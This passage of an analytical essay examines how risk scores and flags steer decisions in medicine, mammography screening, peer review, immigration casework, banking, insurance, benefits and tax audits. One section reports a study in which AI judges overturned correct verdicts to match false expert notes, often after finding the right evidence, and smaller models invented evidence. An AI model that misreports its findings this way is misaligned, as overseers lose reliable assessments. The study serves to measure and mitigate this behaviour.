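Deciders can also catch a checking system's mistakes. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied this at a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate and a model gives them a risk score for each report. For a time, a technical fault caused the system to display some wrong scores. The researchers later calculated the correct scores and compared them with the ones displayed.

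The staff changed their decisions after the tool arrived, so it did influence them. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They did not know about the fault, but they knew what the caller had alleged and could look up the family's records, so they had a good deal of information that did not depend on the score. The physicians listening to heart sounds had only the recording and its picture. This study comes closer to ordinary work than any other evidence on automation bias, with experienced staff, real consequences and errors that no researcher planted.

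Elsewhere, people ignore flags almost by habit. Too many false alarms cause alert fatigue, in which staff stop paying attention to alerts, including the correct ones. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed earlier studies and found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of alerts about prescriptions. Many of the alerts were irrelevant, so a high override rate does not mean that the clinicians were careless. *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (Nanji et al., 2014) found that doctors overrode just over half of the alerts, and that only about half of those overrides were appropriate.

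Overruling a system is therefore not proof of good judgment. The Allegheny staff improved their decisions by overriding scores selectively. Doctors who dismiss every alert avoid commission errors, but they also get no help with dangerous prescriptions.

Some decision-makers never see the flag. Medcalf, in *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, reports on a large trial that gave doctors in British primary care AI-enabled stethoscopes. The stethoscopes did not significantly increase the number of heart failure diagnoses, mainly because many doctors did not use them consistently. Doctors who used them as intended made faster and more frequent diagnoses, but they may also have been the doctors most alert to heart disease.

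Adding flags to catch more problems can make fatigue worse. Taib and colleagues suggest that vendors should prioritize reducing missed cancers, since readers can dismiss false flags. But in their experiment, a mammogram with four or more marks took 34 seconds to read, and one with none took 25. Nine extra seconds is worthwhile if it helps find a cancer, but on each of several hundred mammograms it would add about an hour to a reader's day or force them to look less carefully at something else.

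### When steering improves the outcome

AI can pull attention away from unflagged areas and still improve decisions. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* describes a 2025 study that tracked radiologists' eyes. With AI, they spent more time looking at the areas it had flagged and less at the rest of the breast, and their accuracy improved. The study's lead author, Jessie Gommers, told RSNA in *AI Spots More Lesions on Mammograms* that relying too much on wrong suggestions could lead to missed cancers. She said the risk is relatively low because AI now reads mammograms about as well as radiologists do, which corresponds to a small w in the formula.

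The best test of this claim is a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI. Normally, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each one for risk and sent about 90% of them to a single radiologist, who could see the AI's output. Interim results in *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* showed 6.1 cancers detected per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, the same rate of false alarms, and 44% less reading work for radiologists.

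Some cancers found at screening might never have caused harm, so finding more of them is not conclusive. The number of cancers that appear between screenings is more informative because it includes those the readers missed. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that such cancers were 12% less common in the AI group. That difference could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that the lighter checking let more cancers through. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it.

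Two national programs had similar results. In Germany, where AI supported part of a program with 463,094 women, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, and recalled women at about the same rate. In Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 after the program began using AI, while false alarms fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. Neither program assigned women at random, so the Swedish figures are the strongest evidence of the three.

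The Swedish AI had more influence than CAD ever did. It directed where radiologists looked and also determined how many of them read each image, so most women had one reader instead of two. The third premise of the argument for hidden decision power is that unflagged cases get less scrutiny, and here that was deliberate policy. The policy worked for the women in the trial as a group. But because the trial compared whole groups, it cannot show whether a second radiologist would have found a particular woman's cancer after the AI gave it a low score.

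## How the wording of a flag changes the verdict

When Kentucky turned its risk scores into recommendations, judges granted lenient bail more often. This is an example of framing, a change in how a checking system presents its assessment while the assessment itself stays the same. The steering effect compares a flagged case with an unflagged one, whereas the framing effect compares two versions of the same flag:

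framing effect = P(outcome | version A, assessment s, facts x) − P(outcome | version B, assessment s, facts x)

Suppose a ward moves 40% of patients to intensive care when the alert reads "high risk", but only 30% of equally ill patients when it reads "12% chance of deterioration". Some of that 10-percentage-point difference may come from information rather than framing, because "high risk" could mean 12% or 60%, and the physicians who saw the number had a more precise estimate. Any comparison of a label with a number has this problem unless people know what range the label covers.

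### Labels, numbers and highlights

The same information about a risk can sound better or worse depending on how it is worded. A patient with a 12% chance of getting worse has an 88% chance of not getting worse, and a screen that shows the 88% sounds more reassuring. In a 1982 experiment by Barbara McNeil and colleagues, physicians choosing between surgery and radiation for lung cancer picked surgery more often when they saw the share of patients who survived it than when they saw the share who died.

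Highlighting affects what the decider reads closely. The colored dots on Wikipedia and the marks on mammograms both worked this way. Software can do the same inside a document, for example by highlighting two complaints in an employee's otherwise excellent ten-year record. Both complaints may be real, but a manager in a hurry might read little else.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) studied how much detail a flag should give by having people online judge whether statements were true or false. An AI estimated the probability x that each statement was true, and its estimates were calibrated, so about 80% of the statements it rated at 80% were true. The study measured V(x), the probability that a person judges a statement correctly after seeing x, and found that V is convex, meaning its curve bends upward.

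Suppose half of a batch of statements have an estimate of 70% and the other half 90%. The system could show the exact figure for each statement or show 80% for all of them. If V is convex, the average of V(70%) and V(90%) is at least as high as V(80%), so people do at least as well with the exact figures as with 80%.

In practice, people were about as accurate with a three-level "stoplight" as with exact figures, and significantly less accurate with no AI estimate. But the best amount of detail may depend on what the decider already knows. Agarwal and colleagues cite work by Dreyfuss and Hoong in which a two-way recommendation beat the exact figure when people knew nothing that the AI did not.

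The researchers also expressed the stoplight's levels as probabilities to avoid framing effects, so their experiment did not test whether a red "Likely False" would influence people more than "20%". It does support the premise that accuracy alone does not settle how to word a flag. If three levels work about as well as exact figures, a vendor can justify either, but the choice can still affect particular cases. For example, statements rated at 65% and 95% might share a level, and the fact-checker would see "80%" for both.

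The fact-checkers in this experiment relied on the AI too little. When the AI was confident, they would have been right more often if they had followed it. They gave the AI's estimates about the right weight, so the researchers attribute the problem almost entirely to the fact-checkers' overconfidence in their own knowledge. The physicians listening to heart sounds made the opposite mistake when they gave up correct answers for wrong suggestions. More forceful wording might have helped the fact-checkers, but it would probably have made the physicians' mistakes worse.

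### When rejecting takes more work than accepting

A flag's presentation includes what the decider has to do in response. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend which cases caseworkers should deal with next and what action to consider. According to training manuals the Guardian reported on in November 2024, officials had to tick boxes and write an explanation to reject a recommendation about returning someone to another country, but could accept it by clicking a button, without giving a reason.

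A simple model shows what such a difference can do. Suppose a caseworker thinks there is a probability q that a recommendation is wrong. Wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting are equally bad in the caseworker's eyes, with a cost of V, and writing the explanation has a cost of k. Accepting has an expected cost of q·V, and rejecting has an expected cost of (1 − q)·V + k. The caseworker will therefore reject only if

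q > 1/2 + k/(2V)

If the explanation takes no effort, the caseworker rejects any recommendation that is more likely wrong than right. If writing it is 40% as bad as making a mistake, the caseworker has to be more than 70% sure that the recommendation is wrong before rejecting it. If writing it is as bad as making a mistake, the caseworker never rejects anything. A long queue raises k, the burden of writing the explanation, because the time it takes is taken from other cases.

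The Home Office says IPIC only makes recommendations. According to the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), a ruling by the UK's freedom of information regulator, the ministry said the tool follows rules and is not trained on data. The ministry also said it encourages staff to reject inappropriate recommendations and sets no targets for how many they accept. Staff who accept a recommendation still have to enter the action in another system before it takes effect, which reduces the difference in effort between accepting and rejecting. The ICO accepted this account, but it was ruling on whether the ministry could keep parts of its documents secret, not on whether the tool influences caseworkers.

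Asking people to explain why they rejected a recommendation can reveal faults in the tool. It may also discourage them from dismissing recommendations out of habit, as many doctors do with prescription alerts. The extra effort doesn't always stop people from overriding the tool. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County sometimes needed a supervisor's approval to override a score, but they knew enough about each family that they probably had strong doubts when the score was wrong. The extra work matters most when the person deciding has some doubt but no proof.

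### Whether people think the flag comes from an AI

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested whether teachers respond differently to a wrong grade when they think an AI gave it. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's work and told them that either a colleague or an AI had suggested a mark of 5 out of 10. A checklist showed which of the student's five answers were correct. Some teachers saw work with four correct answers, which deserved an 8, and others saw work with one, which deserved a 2. Each teacher then gave a mark.

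When the suggested mark was too harsh, the teachers' own marks were an average of 1.4 points from the fair mark if they thought the suggestion came from a colleague, and 1.6 points if they thought it came from an AI. After adjusting for other differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated that the AI label increased this distance by 0.3 points, or 22%, compared with the colleague label. The percentage sounds much larger, although both figures describe the same result.

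When the suggested mark was too lenient, the average gap was 1.9 points if the mark was labelled as a colleague's and 1.8 if it was labelled as an AI's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The teachers therefore left more of the lenient error uncorrected, whoever they thought had made it. The AI label made a clear difference only when the suggested mark was too harsh. No group graded the work without a suggested mark, so the experiment cannot show how much the 5 itself influenced the teachers.

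Goulas and colleagues suggest that harshness made the AI seem competent, and they attribute most of the effect to its perceived ability. But they also report that teachers rated the AI's ability below a colleague's in both situations, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The teachers gave these ratings after marking the work, so some may have been justifying their marks.

Naming an AI as the source does not always matter. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey experiment with 1,601 Americans that used messages about public policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. According to Hedrih's *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (2026), the messages changed people's views by almost 10 percentage points on average, whether the label named an AI or a human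 expert. Most participants believed the labels. The label might have mattered to the teachers because a bare mark gives people little to go on except its source, while an argument can be judged on its content. But the two experiments also differed in many other ways.

Warning people that an AI can be wrong may do more than telling them it is an AI. In an experiment described in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants who were warned later said they had noticed mistakes, compared with 81.6% of those who were not. These figures rely on memory, and among those who had noticed mistakes, the two groups gave similar estimates of how often the AI was wrong. People who followed more of the AI's bad advice also tended to find the AI more helpful, so a vendor that judges its flags by customer satisfaction could get its best ratings from the people its mistakes mislead the most.

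### Written comments on peer reviews

Language models can write comments as well as scores, so they can raise objections and suggest how the decider should respond. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large AI conference, tested such comments on its peer reviewers in 2024. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment, which covered almost 45,000 reviews of about 11,500 papers.

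The system read each selected review alongside the paper and looked for vague criticism, questions the paper might already answer, and unprofessional remarks. It sent the reviewer suggestions on specific comments, usually three or four per review. The reviewer could ignore them all, and the system could not change the review. To keep the system from influencing the verdict, the researchers hid the reviewer's scores from it and did not design it to suggest new criticisms.

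About 27% of reviewers who received suggestions revised their reviews, compared with 9% of the control group. Those who revised after receiving suggestions added 80 words on average. Two AI researchers compared 100 revised reviews with the originals without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. All 100 revised reviews had adopted most of their suggestions, so the 89% is a best-case figure.

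A suggestion can change what a reviewer asks for. In one case, a reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The system noted that the paper seemed to include results for Llama 2-7B and asked if this answered the question. The reviewer then asked for results on Llama 3 with a particular dataset. The suggestion cleared up a misunderstanding, but it left the authors with a more specific demand.

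The suggestions showed little sign of affecting the verdicts. On average, reviewers' scores changed by similar amounts in both groups. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review selected for suggestions and 30.8% of papers with none, a difference that was not statistically significant. A modest effect is still possible. A rough calculation from the group sizes gives a range from almost no change to an increase of about three percentage points, and the upper end would mean some 230 more acceptances among the papers with a selected review.

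The experiment is good evidence that AI comments can improve the reasoning behind a decision without changing the outcome much. But this system was unusually restrained. It mostly asked reviewers to clarify what they already thought, they could ignore it without effort, and its suggestions went to individual reviewers rather than to the people who made the final decisions. A system that told the final decision-makers "this criticism is unfounded" could have far more influence.

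### AI judges that follow a false note

The decider may itself be an AI. Companies increasingly use AI agents for long computer tasks, such as moving a database or fixing a program, and another AI to judge whether the agent succeeded. These judges can run code and inspect files, so they can check the result themselves. But they may also receive a note from a person or a cheaper AI that has already screened the work.

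In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when such a note is wrong. They had four AI judges assess work from five sets of tasks, first without a note and then with one that contradicted their verdict. The note claimed that a domain expert had reviewed the work and determined "with confidence" that it had failed, or that it had succeeded. The note overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that a judge had got right. In one case, a judge confirmed that an agent had moved all 200 rows of a database, but marked the work as failed because of the note.

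In a further test, the researchers varied the wording of a note given to one of the judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had to list the kinds of error in a failed piece of work. A note claiming that a particular error was present had much more influence than one asking the judge to check for it. "Definitely" had more influence than "likely", which had more than "might". Notes attributed to a domain expert had the most influence, and those attributed to an earlier AI judge had the least. A note that named a source but made no claim had almost no effect.

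On four of the five sets of tasks in the main experiment, a false note was more likely to make a judge fail good work than pass bad work. This resembles the teachers' greater acceptance of harsh marks from an AI, but that result concerns who the teachers thought had given the mark, whereas both kinds of false note were attributed to the same expert.

The Claude judges followed false notes slightly more often when they investigated for longer. When a false note misled them, they had usually found the right evidence and reached the right conclusion, then reversed it to agree with the note. This happened in 67% of Sonnet 4.6's harmful reversals and 75% of the other Claude judge's. The two smaller models failed in more varied ways, sometimes by inventing evidence or stopping early. The more capable judges in this study were no less susceptible, though stronger models have come out since.

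Telling a judge to ignore earlier verdicts seems an obvious solution. Brown and colleagues tried this and three other safeguards on Sonnet 4.6:

| Safeguard | Correct verdicts the note overturned | Wrong verdicts the note corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| Tell the judge not to defer to earlier verdicts | 5% | 12% |
| Give it advice drawn from its past work | 8% | 13% |
| Make it cite evidence for each requirement | 16% | 19% |
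| Have a second check of every failing verdict | 16% | 29% |

The instruction not to defer prevented most of the harm but also most of the helpful corrections. Only about a third of the helpful corrections came from better investigation, such as a check the judge had skipped before.

The instruction stops the notes from spoiling 13% of the judge's correct verdicts, but also from correcting 18% of its wrong ones. If a is the share of disagreements with the notes in which the judge is right, the instruction improves accuracy when 0.13·a > 0.18·(1 − a), or when a is more than about 58%. If the judge is right in 80 of 100 disagreements, the notes spoil about 14 verdicts and correct 6 without the instruction, and spoil 4 and correct about 2 with it. If the judge is right in only 40, the notes spoil about 7 and correct 18 without the instruction, and spoil 2 and correct only about 7 with it. An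 operator therefore needs to know how reliable its screening notes are before it tells a judge to disregard them.

### Is a flag with reasons easier to contest?

One could argue that written flags give a system less hidden power than scores do. A score of 83 gives the decider no reasoning to dispute, but the decider can easily check a comment that a paper already includes the results a reviewer called missing. The ICLR reviewers do seem to have been selective. They adopted only 17.7% of the suggestions, and even those who revised their reviews left out about three in ten of those they received.

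This argument works best when a reason points to something the decider can check quickly, and it assumes that the decider will act on what the check reveals. The Claude judges often did not. However, the notes they received claimed a verdict without giving reasons, so the experiment does not directly test flags that give reasons. Making the judge cite evidence for its own verdict reduced the harm only from 18% to 16%.

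Reasons can also make a wrong flag more convincing. The policy messages changed people's views because they were persuasive, and a language model can write a persuasive case for a mistaken flag. A decider who distrusts a score can disregard it in a second, but answering three plausible paragraphs takes time, which raises k, the burden of rejecting the flag. Even if every statement in those paragraphs is true, they can mislead by leaving others out. The stated reasons may also differ from what produced the flag, as when the Claude models that accepted false findings about medical images cited the image as their reason.

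The people affected by a decision often cannot see the reasons. At ICLR, only the reviewer and the program chairs could read the AI's suggestions. Authors saw only the finished review, so they could answer its criticisms but could not tell which ones an AI had helped to sharpen. The Home Office withheld parts of IPIC's user guides because people could use them to make their own cases seem low priority, and the ICO allowed this. A caseworker can reject IPIC's recommendation, but the migrant may never learn that the tool made one.

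## Flags in credit, fraud and benefits screening

Banks, benefit offices, tax authorities and insurers use checking systems to choose which cases staff should examine. A flag often delays or withholds money before anyone has looked at the case. A bank customer whose payment is delayed may never learn that software flagged her.

### A bank alert, from score to closed account

Suppose a customer sends $4,000 to a builder she has never paid before. A fraud model scores the payment just before the money leaves, using details such as the amount, the device and the recipient's account. If the score is above the threshold, the bank's software may hold the payment and add an alert to a queue. An analyst checks the account's history, perhaps calls the customer, and releases or blocks the payment. The builder goes unpaid in the meantime. Since October 2024, British banks that suspect fraud have been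 able to hold an outgoing payment for up to 72 hours longer than before.

Banks also look for money laundering, usually after the payments have gone through. Software flags patterns such as repeated cash deposits just below the amount a bank must report. An analyst closes the alert or passes it to an investigator, who decides whether to send the government a suspicious activity report. US banks generally have 30 days to file one, and the law forbids them to tell the customer about it. The bank may also close the account, especially after several reports. A customer with an innocent explanation may never get the chance to give it, because she doesn't know what the bank suspects.

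US financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2023, according to the Treasury's financial crimes unit. The number of alerts is much larger. The Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, surveyed 19 banks that reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed about 640,000 reports, or one for every 25 alerts. More recent figures come mostly from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. *AML False Positive Report*, published by the compliance software vendor Facctum, says that 1% to 5% of alerts lead to a report and that 85% to 95% are false positives. In a 2025 survey by the consulting firm EY, Nordic banks also described high false positive rates and expected more alerts over the next two years.

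None of these figures is a true error rate. An analyst closes an alert when she sees too little reason to report it, and usually nobody finds out whether she was right. A report expresses a suspicion, which may also be wrong.

Estimates of the time each alert takes vary widely, partly because they cover different tasks. Facctum says an investigation takes 20 to 60 minutes and a large bank can get more than 10,000 alerts a day. At that rate, the bank would need between 400 and 1,250 analysts working eight-hour days. The trade publication Retail Banker International reports that US regulators allow about two hours for filing a report, while other studies estimate up to 22 hours per alert, including investigation and review.

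An analyst who closes 24 alerts out of 25 may well develop alert fatigue. Automation bias is also a concern. *Another potential AI problem* (Crosman, 2026) reports that bank leaders worry about bored employees missing the mistakes of models that are usually right. *Bias in the Loop* (Ugale, 2026) recommends testing how government fraud examiners use a tool as well as how accurate it is.

A bank has an incentive to set a low threshold for money-laundering alerts, because regulators can fine it heavily for missing a case, while customers bear much of the harm from a false alarm. A bank that sets its threshold this way is in effect applying the threshold rule for content moderation with part of the harm from false alarms left out.

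### When the reviewer only signs

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a system called PxDx at the US health insurer Cigna. The software compared the diagnosis on each claim with the tests and treatments Cigna accepted for that diagnosis, and flagged claims that didn't match. Company doctors then signed the denials in batches. According to internal records, they denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

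Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was simple sorting software without AI, that it sped up payment for routine tests, and that it never denied anyone care because the review took place after treatment. But patients could still receive the bill, and Cigna reportedly estimated in an internal document that only 5% of them would appeal.

If the 1.2-second figure is right, the doctors had formal authority but almost no effective power. In Aghion and Tirole's model, E, the chance that the superior studies the case herself, would be close to zero. The case also suggests that a checking system's power doesn't depend on how sophisticated it is, since a list of matching codes was enough when nobody looked any further.

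In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax authority began using a self-learning model in 2013 to score parents' applications for the risk of errors and fraud, and officials reviewed the highest-scoring ones by hand. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that these officials got no explanation for high scores. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The country's data protection authority found this unlawful and discriminatory, and fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and other uses of nationality data.

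The affair affected tens of thousands of parents. Many had to repay years of benefits, sometimes tens of thousands of euros, because of small mistakes in their paperwork. The government resigned over it in January 2021, and in 2022 it acknowledged institutional racism at the tax authority.

The model caused only part of this. In one of the best-known episodes, the authority stopped payments to more than 200 families because it suspected their childminding agency, not because of the model's scores. The harsh repayments came from how officials and courts read the law, but that reading also made each flag more powerful. If a reviewer can find a small mistake in most files, and a family can lose the whole benefit over any mistake, being selected for review is almost the same as losing the benefit.

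### The UK's model for benefit advances

Universal Credit is the UK's main benefit for people of working age. New claimants wait weeks for their first payment and can ask for an advance, which they later repay. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion in 2024–25. A machine learning model scores requests for fraud risk and sends the riskiest to an employee, who approves or declines them.

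DWP has taken unusual care to keep the flag from influencing the decision. According to its fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), employees do not see the score and are not told that the model sent them the request. DWP also mixes in randomly chosen requests that the model rated as low risk. Employees therefore have little chance to defer to the model, and almost all of the model's influence comes from choosing whose requests get examined. The Dutch officials were in a worse position because they knew that an application had scored high but not why.

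The transparency record for DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* is also evidence for the third premise, that unflagged cases get less scrutiny than they would without a checking system. DWP used to make everyone attend an appointment to verify their circumstances before it paid an advance. The model and other data-driven controls replaced that rule. Most claimants benefited, because they now typically get their money on the day they ask for it.

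Claimants whom the model flags wait longer, typically by one day when an employee approves the request. That is short, but people ask for advances because they can't pay their bills. The National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* reports that older claimants and non-UK nationals were more likely to have to find extra evidence.

DWP's assessment compared how often the model flagged different groups and how often an employee then rejected the request, which DWP counts as a correct flag. In this table, 1 would mean no difference from the comparison group:

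| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of a flag | Likelihood that a flag was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |

The model flagged people aged 55 to 65 almost three times as often as those aged 35 to 44, and its flags on the older group were much less likely to be correct, which strongly suggests that it overestimated their risk. The result for non-UK nationals is harder to interpret. Flags on them were correct about as often as flags on UK nationals, as one would expect if the model judged both groups equally well. But a non-UK national with an honest request was more than twice as likely to be held up as a UK national with one.

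DWP considers it a good sign when a group gets more flags and a larger share of them are correct, as with the youngest claimants. But a larger share of correct flags may mean that the model flags a group too rarely for its level of risk. The share also depends on employees' decisions, so if they were unfairly suspicious of a group, their wrongful rejections would count as correct flags.

DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns of discrimination" and promised to retrain the model. Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that an earlier internal analysis found disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, but that DWP saw "no immediate concerns of unfair treatment". The 2025 assessment could not test for racial bias because too few flagged claimants had answered the optional questions about their background. *What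 is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) quotes Amnesty International's complaint that DWP may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination".

In August 2026, the IMA, the watchdog for EU citizens' rights in the UK, accepted DWP's safeguards and closed its inquiry. According to its report *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), classified evidence showed that the model does not use nationality or anything similar as a risk factor. That rules out the most direct form of discrimination, which the Dutch model had, but it does not explain why non-UK nationals got more than twice as many flags. Other details of a claim can differ between groups, so a model may treat groups differently even without data on who belongs to them.

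The model's benefits are also uncertain. DWP found that flagged requests were fraudulent 2.9 times as often as those in a random sample. If 2% of all requests were fraudulent, about 6% of the flagged ones would be, and the rest would come from honest people. Schofield (2025), the department's top official, says in the letter *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* that employees rejected about 7,000 flagged requests over three years, which saved less than £5 million. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, told Trendall that this "raises questions about the proportionality of that tool". DWP replied that the model is three times better at identifying fraud risk and that "real people always make the final call".

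In October 2026, an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, how many of these referrals were upheld, and how the rates differed between groups. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave no figures and said that DWP does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". This is consistent with the advances model, which refers requests for a review before payment. But that review can still end in a refusal, and the model determines who faces it.

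DWP is expanding this kind of selection. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reported that DWP had one machine learning model in use and four in development or testing. DWP is now testing AI to choose which existing Universal Credit claims to review, and again says staff will make all the decisions, according to International Business Times UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

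### Who gets a tax audit in the United States

The best evidence on how selection affects different groups comes from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which collects US federal taxes. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) studied about 148 million tax returns and 780,000 audits, mainly for the tax year 2014. The IRS does not record race, so the study used each taxpayer's name and neighborhood to estimate the probability that the person was Black.

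Elzayn and colleagues then calculated the gap in audit rates between Black and other taxpayers in two ways. One method counts a taxpayer with a 70% probability of being Black as 70% Black and 30% not, which mixes the two groups and tends to understate the gap. The other fits a straight line to audit rates as that probability rises and takes the difference between the line's values at 0% and 100%, which tends to overstate the gap. The true gap lies between the two results if Black taxpayers are audited more often than others with the same probability, and if audits become more common as the probability rises among people of the same race. They checked both conditions on taxpayers whose self-reported race appeared in other government records, and the results supported both.

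One study found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, or about 1.2% to 1.7% compared with 0.4%. Much of the gap came from audits of people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which supplements the pay of low and moderate earners. The US Government Accountability Office cites an estimate of 78%. Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the credit, but that does not fully explain the gap, because the IRS also audited Black claimants 2.9 to 4.4 times as often as other claimants.

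The IRS selects these returns through a largely automated process that does not use race. The gap persisted among people who had underreported similar amounts, so differences in unpaid tax don't fully explain it. Elzayn and colleagues traced much of it to what the IRS had chosen to look for. Its main program for these audits searched for people who claimed too much in tax credits, often because a child did not meet the legal requirements. Black claimants appeared more likely to make this error. But the largest amounts of unpaid tax came from people who hid business income and so seemed poor enough for the credit, and these people were disproportionately not Black.

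To test this explanation, the researchers simulated other ways of selecting returns. An algorithm that predicted excessive credits selected Black claimants at a higher rate than others, while one that predicted the largest total of unpaid tax selected them at a lower rate. The second approach would recover more money with the same number of audits, but each audit would cost more. This is strong evidence for the fourth premise, that accuracy alone does not settle what to flag, because both algorithms could predict their targets perfectly and still select different people.

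An audit can also harm low-income taxpayers before anyone examines the return, because the IRS typically freezes their refunds during the audit. The IRS does about 70% of its audits by mail, and it generally rejects the disputed claim if the taxpayer doesn't answer in time. Someone who has moved or can't find the right documents may therefore lose the credit without an examiner weighing the evidence.

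The IRS publicly acknowledged the racial disparities in May 2023. It has since reduced its audits of EITC claimants, adopted a new scoring model and designed pilots of two machine learning models, according to *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by TIGTA, the inspector general that oversees the agency. One pilot focuses on claimants' business expenses, in line with what Elzayn and colleagues found. The IRS also blames gaps in its data, particularly missing Social Security numbers for Black and Hispanic fathers, which make it harder to confirm that a child qualifies. It has filled in many of the missing numbers for mothers but fewer for fathers.

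These changes address the causes the research identified, but nobody can yet say how well they have worked. The inspector general complained that the IRS had set no measurable goals for reducing the disparity. The agency agreed to set such goals and to monitor the demographics of its audits every year.

### Learning only from the cases someone examined

Tax and benefit officials learn the truth only about the cases they examine, so their records contain selective labels. Suppose two groups of 10,000 people both have a fraud rate of 5%. Officials audit 900 people in the first group and find 45 cases of fraud. They audit 100 people in the second and find 5. A model trained on the raw counts will estimate nine times as much fraud in the first group as in the second.

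If the officials divide next year's 1,000 audits in proportion to the fraud they found, they will again audit 900 people in one group and 100 in the other, and again find about 45 cases and 5. The new results will seem to confirm the model, and this can continue for years even though both groups commit fraud at the same rate. If the officials instead move extra audits to the group with more known fraud, the gap will widen. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) describes the same problem in policing, where officers record more crime in the neighborhoods they watch most closely, and a model trained on those records then sends officers back to the same neighborhoods.

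In this example, dividing by the number of audits solves the problem, since 45 out of 900 and 5 out of 100 are both 5%. But that works only if the people audited are typical of their group. If officials chose the 100 people in the second group because of tips and found 20 cases of fraud, that group would seem to have a fraud rate of 20%, four times that of the first, even though the groups were identical.

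Random audits avoid both problems because they don't select people based on suspicion. If officials audited 400 randomly chosen people in each group, they would expect to find about 20 cases, or 5%, in each. Chance could easily shift either rate by two percentage points, so detecting small differences takes many more audits. Elzayn and colleagues could compare different ways of selecting returns because the IRS had audited almost 72,000 taxpayers at random.

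Random audits also find less fraud. If targeted audits find fraud 15% of the time, 400 of them would find 60 cases, while 400 random audits would find about 20. DWP accepts a small loss of this kind when it examines some low-risk requests, which helps it check what the model misses. But according to Schofield's letter, DWP has no formal program of random checks to measure fraud in advance payments, so it has to infer the amount from its wider fraud statistics.

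Choosing people at random doesn't help if the label is wrong. When someone doesn't answer an IRS audit letter, the agency may reject a valid claim. According to Financial Planning's *IRS tax audits may show unintended racial, ethnic bias*, the GAO warned that planning audits from past results could lead the IRS to select people who tend not to reply, rather than people who broke the rules. The GAO also found that some risk scores had not been updated since 2001. A bank has a similar problem if it trains its next model on its analysts' decisions, because the model will learn to predict whom the analysts reported rather than who was laundering money.

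### Loan officers who disagree with the score

Lenders learn whether an applicant will repay a loan only if they grant it. Loan officers who can override a credit score sometimes lend to people the score would have ruled out, which provides some of the missing evidence. But the officers choose these exceptions for particular reasons, so the results may not apply to the people they still refuse.

An override can improve a decision when the lender has information that the model lacks. In a 2020 field experiment, Costello, Down and Mehta gave randomly selected lenders a slider for adjusting the recommendations of an AI system that assessed business borrowers. These lenders made better credit decisions than those without the slider. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County also had information that their model lacked.

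A study of nine Swiss banks by Martin Brown and colleagues found that loan officers also overrode scores to keep small businesses' ratings stable, raising them after a bad year and lowering them after a good one. Private knowledge about the businesses explained little of this. The officers seemed to be protecting clients from sudden changes in interest rates, which may help the relationship but makes the rating a less accurate measure of risk.

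Even where loan officers have no right to override a score, they may be able to influence it. Berg, Puri and Rocholl studied more than 240,000 loan applications at a German bank where the score decided whether a loan was approved and officers' pay depended on how much they lent. When an application failed, officers often changed the information they had entered and tried again, especially if the score was just short of the cutoff. Loans approved after more attempts were more likely to default. A regression discontinuity at that cutoff would give a misleading result, because applicants just above it would include those whose officers had changed their information until they passed.

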